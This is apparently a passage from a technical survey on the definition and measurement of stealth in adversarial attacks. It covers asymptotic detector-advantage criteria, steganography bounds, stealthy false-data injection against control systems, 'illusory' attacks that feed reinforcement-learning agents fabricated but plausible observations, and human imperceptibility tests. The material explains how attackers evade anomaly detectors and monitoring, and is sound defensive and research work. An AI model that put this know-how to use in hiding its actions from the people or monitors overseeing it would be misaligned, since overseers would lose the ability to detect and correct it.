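This attacker also reaches the success bound. It chooses a misclassified photograph 13.2% of the time and a random benign one otherwise, which raises the error rate from 24.4% to 34.4% at a total variation distance of 0.1. Attacks that alter pixels cannot exceed this rate at the same distance.

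## Asymptotic criteria: how fast the detector's advantage must shrink

Definition 4 requires a detector's advantage ζ to be exactly zero, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum think is unachievable in practice because n is so large. Their looser condition lets ζ stay above zero but requires it to shrink at a certain rate as n grows. This condition is asymptotic, so it does not restrict the value of ζ at any one n.

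### Big-O notation and negligible functions

Big-O notation compares how fast two functions grow or shrink. A function f(n) is in O(g(n)) if there are constants C and n₀ such that

|f(n)| ≤ C·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀

Suppose ζ(n) = 3/n + 50/n². Once n reaches 50, the second term is at most 1/n, so ζ(n) ≤ 4/n, and ζ is in O(1/n) with C = 4 and n₀ = 50. Since the definition allows any constant, 1,000,000/n is in O(1/n) too. But 1/√n is not, because it is √n times as large as 1/n, and √n eventually exceeds any constant.

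Cryptographers usually require a much faster decline. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025), a study of games whose players use cryptography, gives the standard definition. A function δ is negligible if, for every constant c, δ(n) < 1/n^c for all sufficiently large n. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible because it eventually stays below 1/n^c for every c. When c = 10, it does so from n = 59 onwards. The function 1/n^10 is not negligible, because it never falls below 1/n^11.

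A negligible function stays negligible when multiplied by any polynomial, so an adversary gains almost nothing by repeating an attempt n or n³ times. Two families of distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every distinguisher that runs in time polynomial in n has a negligible advantage. Gluch and colleagues let the negligible function depend on the polynomial that limits the distinguisher, so a larger distinguisher may have a larger advantage.

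### Definition 5

In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's Definition 5, an input x is stealthy if

ζ(n) ∈ O(log n / n), where n = |A ∪ B|

A is again the set of adversarial examples and B the set of benign inputs. As in Definition 4, the formula doesn't depend on x. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it only multiplies the result by a constant. The examples below use the natural logarithm and C = 1.

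Fenaux and Kerschbaum don't derive this rate or explain why it suits images. Their definition cites "Equation 4" for ζ, but that equation is the success rule for targeted attacks, so they presumably mean the formula in Definition 4. They never compute ζ in their worked example, projected gradient descent.

The condition is easier to interpret as a count. If A and B have n/2 members each, and the detector flags i members of A and j of B, then ζ = 2|i − j|/n, and the condition becomes |i − j| ≤ ½ log n. The two counts may differ by at most 4 with 10,000 inputs in total, and by at most 6 with a million. Definition 5 therefore allows a small difference between the counts, while Definition 4 allows none.

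The log n / n rate looks lenient by cryptographic standards. It isn't negligible in n, since it is larger than 1/n for all n ≥ 3. How strict it is in practice depends on what n counts.

### If n counts every possible image

There are 256^3,072, or about 10^7398, colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so log n / n is about 10^(−7394). If half of these images were adversarial and half benign, a detector could flag about 8,500 more of one kind than of the other. No experiment could distinguish an advantage this small from zero. Fenaux and Kerschbaum loosened the condition because n is so large, but under this reading the loosened condition is just as unattainable for the same reason.

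Restricting A and B to a small part of the space makes little difference. If only images within the conventional budget of 8/255 around a single photograph count, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, which gives about 10^3780 images and a threshold near 10^(−3776). However, Fenaux and Kerschbaum define inputs as lists of real numbers, of which there are infinitely many, so n is finite only after rounding.

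### If the input space is fixed or grows

A big-O bound can't be used to judge stealth on one fixed input space, because n never changes and any single value of ζ satisfies the inequality for some constant C. Even a detector that is always right, with ζ = 1, satisfies it at n = 10,000 if C is 1,086.

A verdict requires a sequence of ever larger input spaces. If an image has d values with 256 levels each, then n = 256^d and

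log n / n ≈ 5.5·d / 256^d

This threshold falls exponentially in d, while a negligible function of d may fall more slowly. For example, an advantage of 2^(−d) is negligible in d, but at d = 10 it is about 0.001, compared with a threshold of about 5 × 10^(−23). The ratio of the advantage to the threshold grows without limit, so an attack with this advantage violates Definition 5. The threshold therefore falls too slowly to be negligible in n, but meeting it is a stricter requirement than negligibility in d.

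An attack hidden by encryption can violate Definition 5 even though every efficient detector has a negligible advantage against it. In the public-key example of Gluch and colleagues, each input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the two bits differ only in some of the attacker's inputs. A detector can guess the secret key at random, check the guess against the public key, and flag the input if the guess is right and the bits differ. With a 256-bit key, this gives an advantage of 2^(−257), or about 4 × 10^(−78). That is far larger than log n / n, which is about 6 × 10^(−299) if the whole input has 1,000 bits. Lengthening the key and the input in proportion widens the gap.

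### If n is the size of a test set

An experimenter might instead take n to be the number of images in a test. With 5,000 benign and 5,000 adversarial images, the threshold is about 0.0009. Suppose the attack is perfect and the detector flags 5% of both kinds of image in the long run. It will flag about 250 of each in the test, but the difference between the two counts will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 22. The measured ζ therefore has a standard error of 0.0044, nearly five times the threshold.

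Collecting more data makes this worse, because the threshold shrinks roughly as 1/n while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n. The table assumes equal numbers of benign and adversarial images and a 5% flag rate for both.

| Images in total | Threshold, log n / n | Standard error of ζ | Chance that a perfect attack passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 0.014 | 39% |
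| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0044 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000014 | 0.00044 | 2% |

The condition is testable if the detector almost never raises a false alarm. Suppose it flags one benign image in 10,000. In a test with 5,000 images of each kind, a perfect attack nearly always passes, because the standard error is 0.0002, well below the threshold. An attack that the detector flags 1% of the time produces about 50 flags and fails. A larger constant C would also make the test workable at any particular n, but Definition 5 doesn't specify one.

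### The security parameter in cryptography

Cryptographers avoid most of these difficulties by measuring the advantage against a security parameter, a number the system's designer chooses. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) defines a pseudorandom code, whose codewords look like random strings to any efficient observer without the key. Its security parameter, κ, is an input to the key-generation algorithm, so it is a property of the key, not the message.

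Raising the parameter should make an adversary's task much harder while adding little work for honest users. For example, doubling the length of a key from 128 to 256 bits lowers the chance of guessing it from about 3 × 10^(−39) to 9 × 10^(−78), while the message stays the same.

Increasing a scheme's parameters doesn't always make the detector's advantage negligible. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) describes a way to generate keys for watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model's output. Apart from noise, each bit in the last 99% of an n-bit codeword is the sum, modulo 2, of t − 1 secretly chosen bits from the first 1%. With n = 10,000 and t = 3, there are 4,950 pairs of bits that could determine a later bit. With t = 10, there are about 1.9 × 10^12 possible combinations. If the designer raises n but leaves t at 3, the number of pairs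 grows only in proportion to n². A random guess then gives an advantage that shrinks roughly like 1/n², which isn't negligible, so the designer has to raise t as well.

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) uses such a code to choose the random starting values from which an image generator works. Without the key, no efficient detector can tell the watermarked images from unwatermarked ones, even after many queries that build on earlier answers. The watermark therefore can't lower image quality by any efficiently computable measure, because a measure that registered the drop would itself be a detector.

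The detector's advantage can therefore be negligible for images, at least under the usual cryptographic assumptions. But the watermarker controls the image from the start and only has to match other output from the same generator, whereas an attacker who alters a photograph has to match benign photographs and also make a classifier make a mistake.

### Resolution, bit depth and detector size

An attacker's most obvious choices of security parameter are image resolution and bits per value. Neither works by itself, because a detector can shrink the image or round off the extra bits before examining it. If a detector has an advantage of 0.16 on 32 × 32 images, and the attacker's larger images shrink to those same images, the advantage is still at least 0.16. Going from 8 to 16 bits per value lowers the threshold in Definition 5 from about 10^(−7394) to 10^(−14,792) without making the attack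 any harder to detect.

The attacker could use the extra pixels to make a smaller change to each one. In the earlier Gaussian example, where a is the shift per coordinate in noise standard deviations, a must shrink faster than 1/√d for the detector's advantage to vanish. But this also weakens the attack, because the output of a linear model moves by at most a·√d of its natural standard deviations, which is the same quantity that the detector measures.

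The success bound generalizes this. If the best unrestricted detector's advantage must be below 0.0009 and the natural error rate is 24.4%, the attack succeeds at most 24.5% of the time. An attack can combine asymptotic stealth with a high success rate only if the definition restricts the detectors or if, as with the identical twins, the input doesn't determine the correct label.

Limiting detector size provides such a restriction. Raising the limit S adds detectors to the class, so the best advantage can only stay the same or rise, and an attacker can't reduce it by raising S. S determines which detectors a claim of stealth covers.

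In the encryption-based attack of Głuch and colleagues, a better candidate for the security parameter is r, the error rate that an honest learner can achieve. By their formulas, halving r makes the attacker's circuit about 2.5 times as large, but the attack then works against defenders four times as large. This resembles lengthening a key, which increases the computation needed to break a system faster than the computation needed to use it. In their classification tasks, the security parameter sets the strength of the encryption attached to each input, but ordinary photographs have no encryption attached.

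*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) considers a defender who also has a secret: the attacker knows the detector's whole design except for a fixed vector of D bits. The defender can choose a larger D to make the detector harder to evade, whereas an attacker wants a security parameter that makes evasion easier as it grows. The number of possible vectors, 2^D, may also overstate the protection, because the attacker in the paper treats the vector as random and assigns probabilities to its bits. If each bit has only a 0.1 probability of being 1, the uncertainty is about 0.47 bits per position instead of 1.

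### Rates and stated tolerances

No later paper seems to have adopted, amended or criticised Definition 5. Fenaux and Kerschbaum posted their paper in February 2024 and had not revised it by November 2025. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also treats attacks as a game, but it describes them as small perturbations. It scores both players by the model's accuracy under attack and has no separate score for avoiding detection.

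Gluch and colleagues, whose work has the most similar aim, don't require the detector's advantage to shrink at any particular rate. Their definition of a transferable attack limits the difference in flag rates to a tolerance s(n), which may be constant. In one of their results, the tolerance is 0.01 and defenders of the permitted size err at least 10% of the time.

Their definitions are still asymptotic in another way, because they describe a learning task as a family with one member for each input length to measure the computing resources of the attacker and the defender. Their theorem guarantees that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence, but only at half of all input lengths in the long run. The guarantee could therefore fail at the one image size that a particular defender uses.

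A fixed tolerance for a named class of detectors at a named image size avoids this problem and is much easier to test than Definition 5. For a detector that flags 5% of benign images and 5% of adversarial images, about 3,650 images of each kind are enough to measure ζ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. More images make the measurement more precise relative to the tolerance, which doesn't shrink as the test set grows.

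## Stealth under repeated observation

A detector that keeps records can catch an attacker even if every input satisfies a small tolerance on ζ, because each input adds a little evidence. This evidence accumulates with k, the number of observations the detector has collected, whereas the O(log n / n) criterion depends on n, the number of inputs that exist. More observations never hurt the best detector, since it can ignore any it doesn't need.

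### False alarms, missed detections and the Chernoff–Stein lemma

The false-alarm rate, p_F, is the chance that a detector reports an attack when there is none. The detection rate, p_D, is the chance that it reports an attack when there is one, and the missed-detection rate is 1 − p_D. Then ζ = |p_D − p_F|.

The Chernoff–Stein lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the speed at which false alarms can disappear. Suppose the observations are independent, with distribution P under attack and Q otherwise. If the defender accepts a fixed missed-detection rate strictly between 0 and 1, the lowest achievable false-alarm rate falls roughly as

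e^(−k·KL(P‖Q))

With a KL divergence of 0.01 per observation, the false-alarm rate after 1,000 observations is of order e^(−10), or about 0.00005.

To achieve this rate, the detector sums ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over the observations. Under attack, the total grows by KL(P‖Q) per observation on average, so a threshold slightly below k·KL(P‖Q) catches most attacks. Benign inputs rarely reach that threshold, because their likelihood ratio averages 1 and so exceeds e^t with probability at most e^(−t).

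The lemma gives only the leading term of the exponent, and the correction can be large. Suppose a sensor's readings contain Gaussian noise and an attacker shifts every reading by 0.14 noise standard deviations, which gives a KL divergence of 0.01 per reading. The best detector has an advantage of only 0.06 after one reading. After 1,000 readings, its lowest false-alarm rate is 0.000004 if it may miss half of the attacks, but 0.0023 if it may miss only 5%.

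### Cachin's definition of secure steganography

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one, so that an observer doesn't know there is anything to find. Alice sends Bob a holiday photograph with a secret text in its pixels, and Eve, who sees everything they send, has to decide whether it is just a photograph. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a later version of a 1998 paper, treats Eve's decision as a choice between two hypotheses. If Q is the distribution of innocent messages and P the distribution of messages with hidden content, Alice's system is ε-secure when

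KL(Q‖P) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure when the divergence is zero. Here ε limits the evidence in everything Eve sees. If she never accuses an innocent sender, she must miss at least a fraction e^(−ε) of the hidden messages, which is 99% for ε = 0.01. But if Alice sends 1,000 independent photographs at 0.01 each, the total is 10 and the guarantee shrinks to 0.005%.

The order of Q and P matters. Cachin uses KL(Q‖P), which averages over innocent messages, while the lemma above uses KL(P‖Q), which averages over the attacker's inputs. Suppose 1% of Alice's photographs contain a pixel pattern that no innocent photograph has, and the rest are ordinary. Then KL(Q‖P) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because one photograph with the pattern is enough to show that Alice is hiding something. If Eve checks 1,000 of Alice's photographs for the pattern, she misses it with a probability of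 about 0.00004, and this test never raises a false alarm. KL(Q‖P) sets how fast the missed-detection rate can fall at a fixed false-alarm rate, and KL(P‖Q) sets how fast the false-alarm rate can fall at a fixed missed-detection rate.

### The square-root law

If Alice changes a fixed share of a photograph's pixels, a larger photograph gives Eve more evidence, and detection eventually becomes certain. She can stay hidden in larger photographs only by changing a smaller share.

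Let r be the share of the k elements that Alice changes. KL divergence is zero when r is zero and can't be negative, so its graph against r normally has a flat bottom there, and for small r it rises as c·r² per element, where c depends on the kind of change. If the elements are independent, the total is c·k·r². To keep the total within ε, Alice needs

r ≤ √(ε/(c·k)), so the number of changes r·k is at most √(ε·k/c)

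The number of changes Alice can hide therefore grows only with the square root of the size of the cover. Suppose 40% of the bits in a file are ones, and she flips a random share r of all the bits. The share of ones rises to 0.4 + 0.2r, which gives c = 1/12. With ε = 0.01, she can flip about 35 bits out of 10,000, or 346 out of a million. If she flipped 1% of the bits regardless of length, the total divergence would be 0.08 for 10,000 bits and 8.3 for a million.

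The earliest results of this kind concerned a sender who spreads a message over many files. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* explains how to adapt them to a single file. Under the right conditions, the file's capacity should be proportional to the square root of its size. The paper also includes experiments with three real hiding methods.

The law fails if the changes leave the distribution unchanged. In a file whose bits are independent and equally likely to be one or zero, flipping bits at random has no statistical effect, so c is zero and Alice can flip as many as she likes. The capacity of a perfectly secure system therefore grows in proportion to k. According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, nobody is likely to build such a system for complex covers such as digital media, because neither side knows the statistics of the cover source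 perfectly.

Alice is worse off if each change produces something that never occurs in innocent files. KL(Q‖P) per element is then −ln(1 − r), which is close to r when r is small, so it rises linearly from zero. The total is about r·k, the number of changes, and must stay below ε however long the file is. With ε = 0.01, she can make only one change in every hundred files.

The same calculation applies to an attacker who mixes adversarial inputs into benign traffic. If the total divergence is capped at 0.01, the attacker in the earlier four-picture example can send about 40 pictures among 10,000, or 400 among a million. By Pinsker's inequality, no detector then has an advantage above 0.07 on the whole stream.

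### Stealth in control systems

Many machines run under an automatic controller, which reads sensors, estimates the machine's state and sends back commands many times a second. An attacker on the network between the controller and the machine may have to stay hidden for hours, so control researchers defined stealth over time.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, consider an attacker who replaces the commands while the controller watches the measurements for anything unusual. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector ever has a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. Their weaker notion, ε-stealthiness, uses the exponent from the Chernoff–Stein lemma. For every detector whose missed-detection rate never exceeds δ, a constant between 0 and 1,

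limsup (k→∞) −(1/k)·ln p_F ≤ ε

The ε here limits how fast false alarms can disappear, per observation.

*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) keeps the strict definition but uses ε to limit a detector's advantage itself, at every moment after the attack begins. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) states the same limit in terms of total error, requiring every detector's false-alarm and missed-detection rates to add up to at least 1 − ε.

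| Definition | What must hold for every detector | KL divergence over k observations that guarantees it |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly stealthy | p_D never exceeds p_F | 0 |
| ε-stealthy, Bai and colleagues | at a limited missed-detection rate, p_F falls no faster than about e^(−εk) | about εk, if the observations are ergodic |
| ε-stealthy, Khazraei and colleagues | p_D never exceeds p_F + ε | ln(1/(1 − ε²)), whatever k is |

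All the divergences in the table are measured from the attacked observations to the normal ones, the opposite of Cachin's order. For ε = 0.1, Khazraei and colleagues' condition allows a total divergence of 0.01 over the whole attack. Pinsker's inequality would allow about twice that, 2ε² = 0.02, for the same guarantee.

Observations are ergodic if their long-run averages are the same in every run. Without ergodicity, the average divergence can understate how detectable an attack is. For example, an attacker could toss a coin once at the start and then either do nothing or attack with a divergence of 0.02 per observation. The average divergence is 0.01, but a detector that is allowed to miss slightly more than half of such attacks can achieve a false-alarm rate that falls roughly as e^(−0.02k) after k observations.

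### Meeting one definition and failing the other

Bai and colleagues also calculate how much damage an ε-stealthy attacker can do, measured by how badly the controller predicts the next measurement. In their model, the attacker changes commands but not sensor readings, and a strictly stealthy attacker can do no damage. With a single measured output and ε = 0.01, the attacker can raise the variance of the prediction errors by at most 21%. Making ε a hundred times smaller lowers this limit only to 2%, because the damage shrinks with the square root of ε.

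If the attacker can use the commands to steer every measured output freely, adding random noise reaches the limit. The prediction errors remain independent and Gaussian with zero mean, and only their variance rises. The KL divergence is exactly ε per observation, so the attack stays ε-stealthy in the sense of Bai and colleagues for as long as it lasts.

An attack that makes the variance 21% too high isn't stealthy in the sense of Khazraei and colleagues for any ε below 1. The best detector has an advantage of 0.05 after one observation, 0.17 after ten, 0.51 after a hundred and 0.97 after a thousand. The advantage exceeds a cap of 0.1 at the fourth observation. Khazraei and colleagues make the general objection that a divergence that grows in proportion to time may eventually expose the attacker, even if the rate is small.

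Which of the two definitions fits depends on how long the attack must last. If an attacker needs only a few minutes, a low rate of divergence may be enough. If the attack has no set end, the total divergence has to stay bounded, so the evidence per observation must approach zero. An attack with bounded total divergence also satisfies Bai and colleagues' definition for every positive ε.

### Staying hidden while the damage grows

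An attack on a machine that is unstable without its controller can do damage that does not fade, even as the evidence of the attack fades. Suppose the machine's distance from its target position doubles at every step without control. The controller commands a correction of −1.5 times the sensor reading, so the distance halves at every step instead. The sensor is exact, and random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 push the machine around.

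The attacker subtracts 0.01 from the first reading, 0.02 from the second, 0.04 from the third, and so on. If the machine's real distance from its target is x and the attacker subtracts s, the controller reads x − s. One step later, the real distance is 2x − 1.5(x − s) plus a disturbance, and the attacker subtracts 2s. The new reading is therefore 0.5(x − s) plus the same disturbance, which is exactly how readings behave without an attack. After 20 steps, the machine is about 10,000 units from its target, while the controller reads values near zero.

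Only the first reading contains any evidence, so the total KL divergence stays at 0.00005, the amount produced by that reading's shift of 0.01 standard deviations. No detector has an advantage above 0.004, even after a million observations. The success bound for classifiers doesn't apply here, because the damage depends on the machine's real position, which the detector doesn't observe.

Khazraei and Pajic prove a general version for nonlinear systems, assuming the attacker controls all the sensors and knows the system fully. If small differences grow without the controller and fade with it, the attacker can push the machine arbitrarily far while giving the detector an arbitrarily small advantage. Khazraei and colleagues extend the idea to cameras. To attack a lane-keeping car, the attacker would shift the camera image sideways by a growing amount. They find that the attack is easier to hide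 when the controller returns the car to the centre faster, because the controller then removes the initial trace sooner.

The attacker's knowledge matters more when the system is nonlinear. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, show that an attacker with an imperfect estimate of the machine's state can hide only as well as that estimate allows, and only under further conditions. In a linear system, the attacker needs only two sets of constants, which describe how the machine moves and what its sensors measure. A sensor the attacker can't reach may reveal the attack, since it would show where the machine really is.

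### Illusory attacks

A machine-learning agent that acts over time, such as a robot trained by trial and error, faces a similar danger. Attack papers in this field had mostly copied the norm bound from image classification and applied it to each observation separately, which ignores the connections between observations. If an attacker replaces a robot's camera feed with genuine frames in random order, every frame looks normal on its own, but the sequence is physically impossible. Bai and colleagues' formula for the divergence has separate terms for how unusual each prediction error is and how much it depends on the earlier ones.

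Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore limit the KL divergence of whole trajectories. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one episode of a task. Let ρ be the distribution of trajectories that the victim experiences without an attack, and ρ_ν the distribution when an attacker follows strategy ν. An ε-illusory attack is the strategy that most reduces the victim's expected reward, subject to

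KL(ρ‖ρ_ν) ≤ ε

The divergence takes its arguments in the same order as in Cachin's definition, and ε limits the evidence a victim can get from one episode. Evidence can still add up across episodes, because N independent episodes have a divergence of up to N·ε. A perfect illusory attack changes what the victim sees but has a divergence of exactly zero, so it stays hidden over any number of episodes.

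A small example in the paper shows how that is possible. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The victim sees the state, chooses one of two actions and receives a reward. If the reward for a wrong choice is 0, the expected rewards that Franzmeyer and colleagues give imply that the reward for the right choice is 2 in state A and ½ in state B.

- *No attack.* The victim always chooses correctly and earns ⅓·2 + ⅔·½ = 1 on average.
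- *Ordinary attack.* The attacker always shows the wrong state. The victim earns 0 but sees state A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third.
- *Perfect illusory attack.* The attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The victim sees A with probability ⅔·½ = ⅓ and B with probability ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔, exactly as before. It chooses correctly only when the state is B and the attacker leaves it alone, so it earns ⅔·½·½ = 1/6.

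Perfect stealth reduces the attacker's reward by 1/6 of a unit. No perfect attack can do better, because the attacker must disguise a B as an A for every A it disguises as a B, and it already uses all the A's. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers on this example with various limits ε on the divergence. The attackers became more effective as ε rose, until they matched the ordinary attack at a divergence that the paper reports as about 0.11, although the stated probabilities give ⅓·ln 2, or about 0.23.

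The attack in this example can stay hidden only if the victim does not see its rewards, because a reward of zero never occurs without an attack and a single one would reveal it. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim has no independent reward signal once it is in use, and that it judges its own success from the observations, which the attacker controls. They point out that real rewards are often rare or late and so might reveal an attack only after the damage is done.

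### Four simulated environments

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on four standard simulations. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. In Pendulum, it applies a twisting force to keep a pendulum upright. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, it makes a robot move to the right.

The perfect attack uses the symmetry of the starting positions. If the pole starts with a slight lean to the left, the attacker shows the victim the same lean to the right, which is equally likely. The attacker then runs a second copy of the simulation from that false start, feeds it the victim's actions and shows the victim the result. The victim balances the pole in the second copy while the original pole falls over.

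An ε-illusory attacker is trained to lower the victim's reward, with a penalty for detectability. The algorithm raises the penalty's weight whenever the estimated divergence exceeds ε. Fully estimating the divergence would be very hard, so the practical version measures how far each false observation is from the one the simulator predicts from the previous false observation and the victim's action. An L2 budget also limits how far each false observation may be from the true one.

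The victim had an anomaly detector that Tom Haider and colleagues published in 2023. It was trained on unattacked trajectories and scores how surprising each observation is. Franzmeyer and colleagues added a rule that accumulates the scores over an episode and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that 3% of unattacked episodes caused a false alarm. They compared their attacks with SA-MDP, an earlier attack that learns the most damaging changes within the budget. The table shows the victim's average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged. The budget was 0.2 for SA-MDP and the ε-illusory attacks, and 1 for the perfect attacks.

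| Environment | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector had no measurable advantage against the perfect attacks, as the theory requires. These attacks cut the victim's reward by 94% on CartPole but only 29% on Hopper. SA-MDP attacks did the most damage in every environment, but the detector flagged nearly all of them. A victim that switches to a safe mode after an alarm would therefore lose more reward to the illusory attacks than to SA-MDP.

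Ordinary attacks remained detectable with a smaller norm budget. With a budget of 0.05, the detector still flagged between 76% and 100% of SA-MDP episodes. On CartPole, it flagged 87% of episodes under another norm-bounded attack, even though that attack barely lowered the victim's score, which was still 485 out of 500. The norm of each change therefore doesn't reliably show whether a sequence looks genuine.

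The results for the ε-illusory attacks depend on this detector, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to its sensitivity in each environment. A different detector might catch the same attacks. On HalfCheetah, even this detector could reveal an attack over many episodes. It flagged none of the attacked episodes but 3.1% of normal ones, so 100 episodes without an alarm would be suspicious, since that happens only about 4% of the time when there is no attack.

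The attacker in these tests was also unusually powerful, since it knew the simulator's rules exactly and could replace every observation. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences alone may not be enough, and they recommend protecting the sensors and the channels that carry their readings.

### Can people see the difference?

The researchers also showed videos of CartPole and Pendulum to ten graduate students who didn't know the purpose of the study. Each student first watched normal behaviour, then marked whether each of 42 clips showed the same system. The 18 Pendulum clips had 100 frames each and the 24 CartPole clips had ten. The table shows how often the students said the system was different.

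| Clip | Pendulum | CartPole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| ε-illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| Norm-bounded attack | not applicable | 83.3% | 83.3% |

As distinguishers, the students had an advantage of 0.47 against SA-MDP and 0.02 against the illusory attacks, where they flagged unattacked clips slightly more often than attacked ones. A statistical test found no significant difference between illusory and unattacked clips.

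The study clearly shows that people notice the older attacks, but it is weaker evidence that they can't notice the illusory ones. The percentages for each environment are multiples of 1/54 up to rounding, which fits nine people judging six clips of each kind. About 108 answers therefore underlie each figure for the illusory and unattacked clips. Even if the answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points, so an advantage of 0.1 could have gone unnoticed.

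The students also flagged a third of the normal clips, so many students were probably guessing. A ten-frame clip gives a viewer little time to notice that a pole is moving oddly, and someone who watched for an hour would see far more evidence. The attacks in the clips had an extra penalty on the largest single deviation, so they differed slightly from the attacks that the automatic detector faced.

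### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have sometimes called attacks "illusory" without imposing the trajectory limit. *CIVA* (2026), which concerns agents that learn a model of how their camera images change, uses one such attack, "Illusory", for comparison. The attack penalizes the distance between each altered frame and a prediction of the clean frame, measured by the L2 norm or LPIPS. After each search step, it also brings the frame back within a norm budget around the true one.

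That budget rules out the perfect attack's strategy, in which the false trajectory moves ever further from the real one. The penalty doesn't limit the accumulated evidence, because a faint pattern that scores well in each frame can still be detectable over a thousand frames. *CIVA* therefore makes its comparison with a per-frame version of the idea, which doesn't show how well an attack with a true trajectory limit would do.

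Attacks used to train robust agents don't need to be undetectable. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes attacks on observations using constraints such as norm-bounded noise, but it warns that their effects compound along a trajectory. An attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, so the agent learns nothing from it, while one that is too weak doesn't make the agent robust.

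An attacker who intervenes before training can avoid comparison with normal behaviour. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the attacker randomly replaces the rules of the environment in which the agent learns, for example by shuffling the names of the states. Ten states can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the environment looks consistent to the agent under each of them. The attacker limits how much the agent can learn about the true rules, rather than limiting a detector's advantage. An agent that has never seen the unaltered environment has no sample of benign trajectories, so it can't run any of the tests above unless it already knows something about how the environment should behave.

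## Imperceptibility measured by human ratings

An unrestricted attack alters a photograph without a norm budget, for example by recolouring a wall in the background. Researchers have no norm bound to check the change against, so they have to ask people whether it is perceptible. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) report that many papers on such attacks ignore image quality or rely on automatic scores, and that none of the human studies they reviewed offers statistically significant results. They propose defining imperceptibility by human ratings and provide a procedure for testing it.

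### The three-part definition

The definition starts with an original picture x that has exactly one correct label, which the model f gets right. An attacker turns x into x′ by a method that no pixel norm limits. Let P_H(y | x) be the share of people who would give x the label y, and R_H(x) a person's rating of how modified x looks. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

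1. *Same human label.* The label that most people give x′ is the one that most people give x: argmax_y P_H(y | x) = argmax_y P_H(y | x′).
2. *Wrong model output.* The model gives x′ a different label: f(x′) ≠ argmax_y P_H(y | x′).
3. *Δ-imperceptibility.* The mean ratings differ by no more than a tolerance Δ: | E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)] | ≤ Δ, for x drawn from the source distribution.

Without the requirements on x, an attacker could claim success by submitting unchanged an image that the model already misclassified, or by switching the model's output from one correct label to another on an image that showed both a cradle and a teddy bear. The definition excludes pictures generated from scratch because they have no x.

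Raters judge each picture on its own, so the third condition concerns whether a picture looks unsuspicious, not whether it passes a side-by-side comparison. The condition is stated for a single x′, but Fazlija and colleagues test it on averages over many pictures, so the result applies to the attack as a whole, as in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's Definition 4.

Fazlija and colleagues compare altered pictures with the source distribution, the collection that the original pictures come from, because real photographs often fall short of an ideal of realism. Many ImageNet photographs are old, with low resolution and odd lighting, and viewers may find them strange even unaltered. On a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), unaltered photographs in the study averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, so they would fail a standard of +2. The comparison also works for cartoons or virtual-reality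 scenes, which nobody expects to look like photographs.

The result then depends on which collection of photographs the researcher chooses. Fazlija and colleagues removed those with watermarks, filters or discolouration from theirs. People post many filtered pictures on social networks, so a recoloured image would probably stand out less there.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two means are equal and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if they were. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. A larger p-value can mean that there is no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one. If a larger p-value counted as proof of imperceptibility, a researcher could make almost any attack look imperceptible by recruiting too few people.

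An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, by assuming a noticeable difference until the data rule it out. Fazlija and colleagues use the two one-sided tests procedure, which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing how well the body absorbs different versions of a drug:

1. Choose the tolerance Δ.
2. Subtract the mean rating of the altered pictures from that of the real ones. The result is the gap.
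3. Assume that the true gap is Δ or more, so that altered pictures look clearly less real, and test whether the data contradict this.
4. Assume that the true gap is −Δ or less, so that altered pictures look clearly more real, and test this too.
5. Declare the two kinds of picture equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05.

The ratings are not independent, because some people are more suspicious than others and some pictures look odder. So Fazlija and colleagues first fit a statistical model that allows for both kinds of variation.

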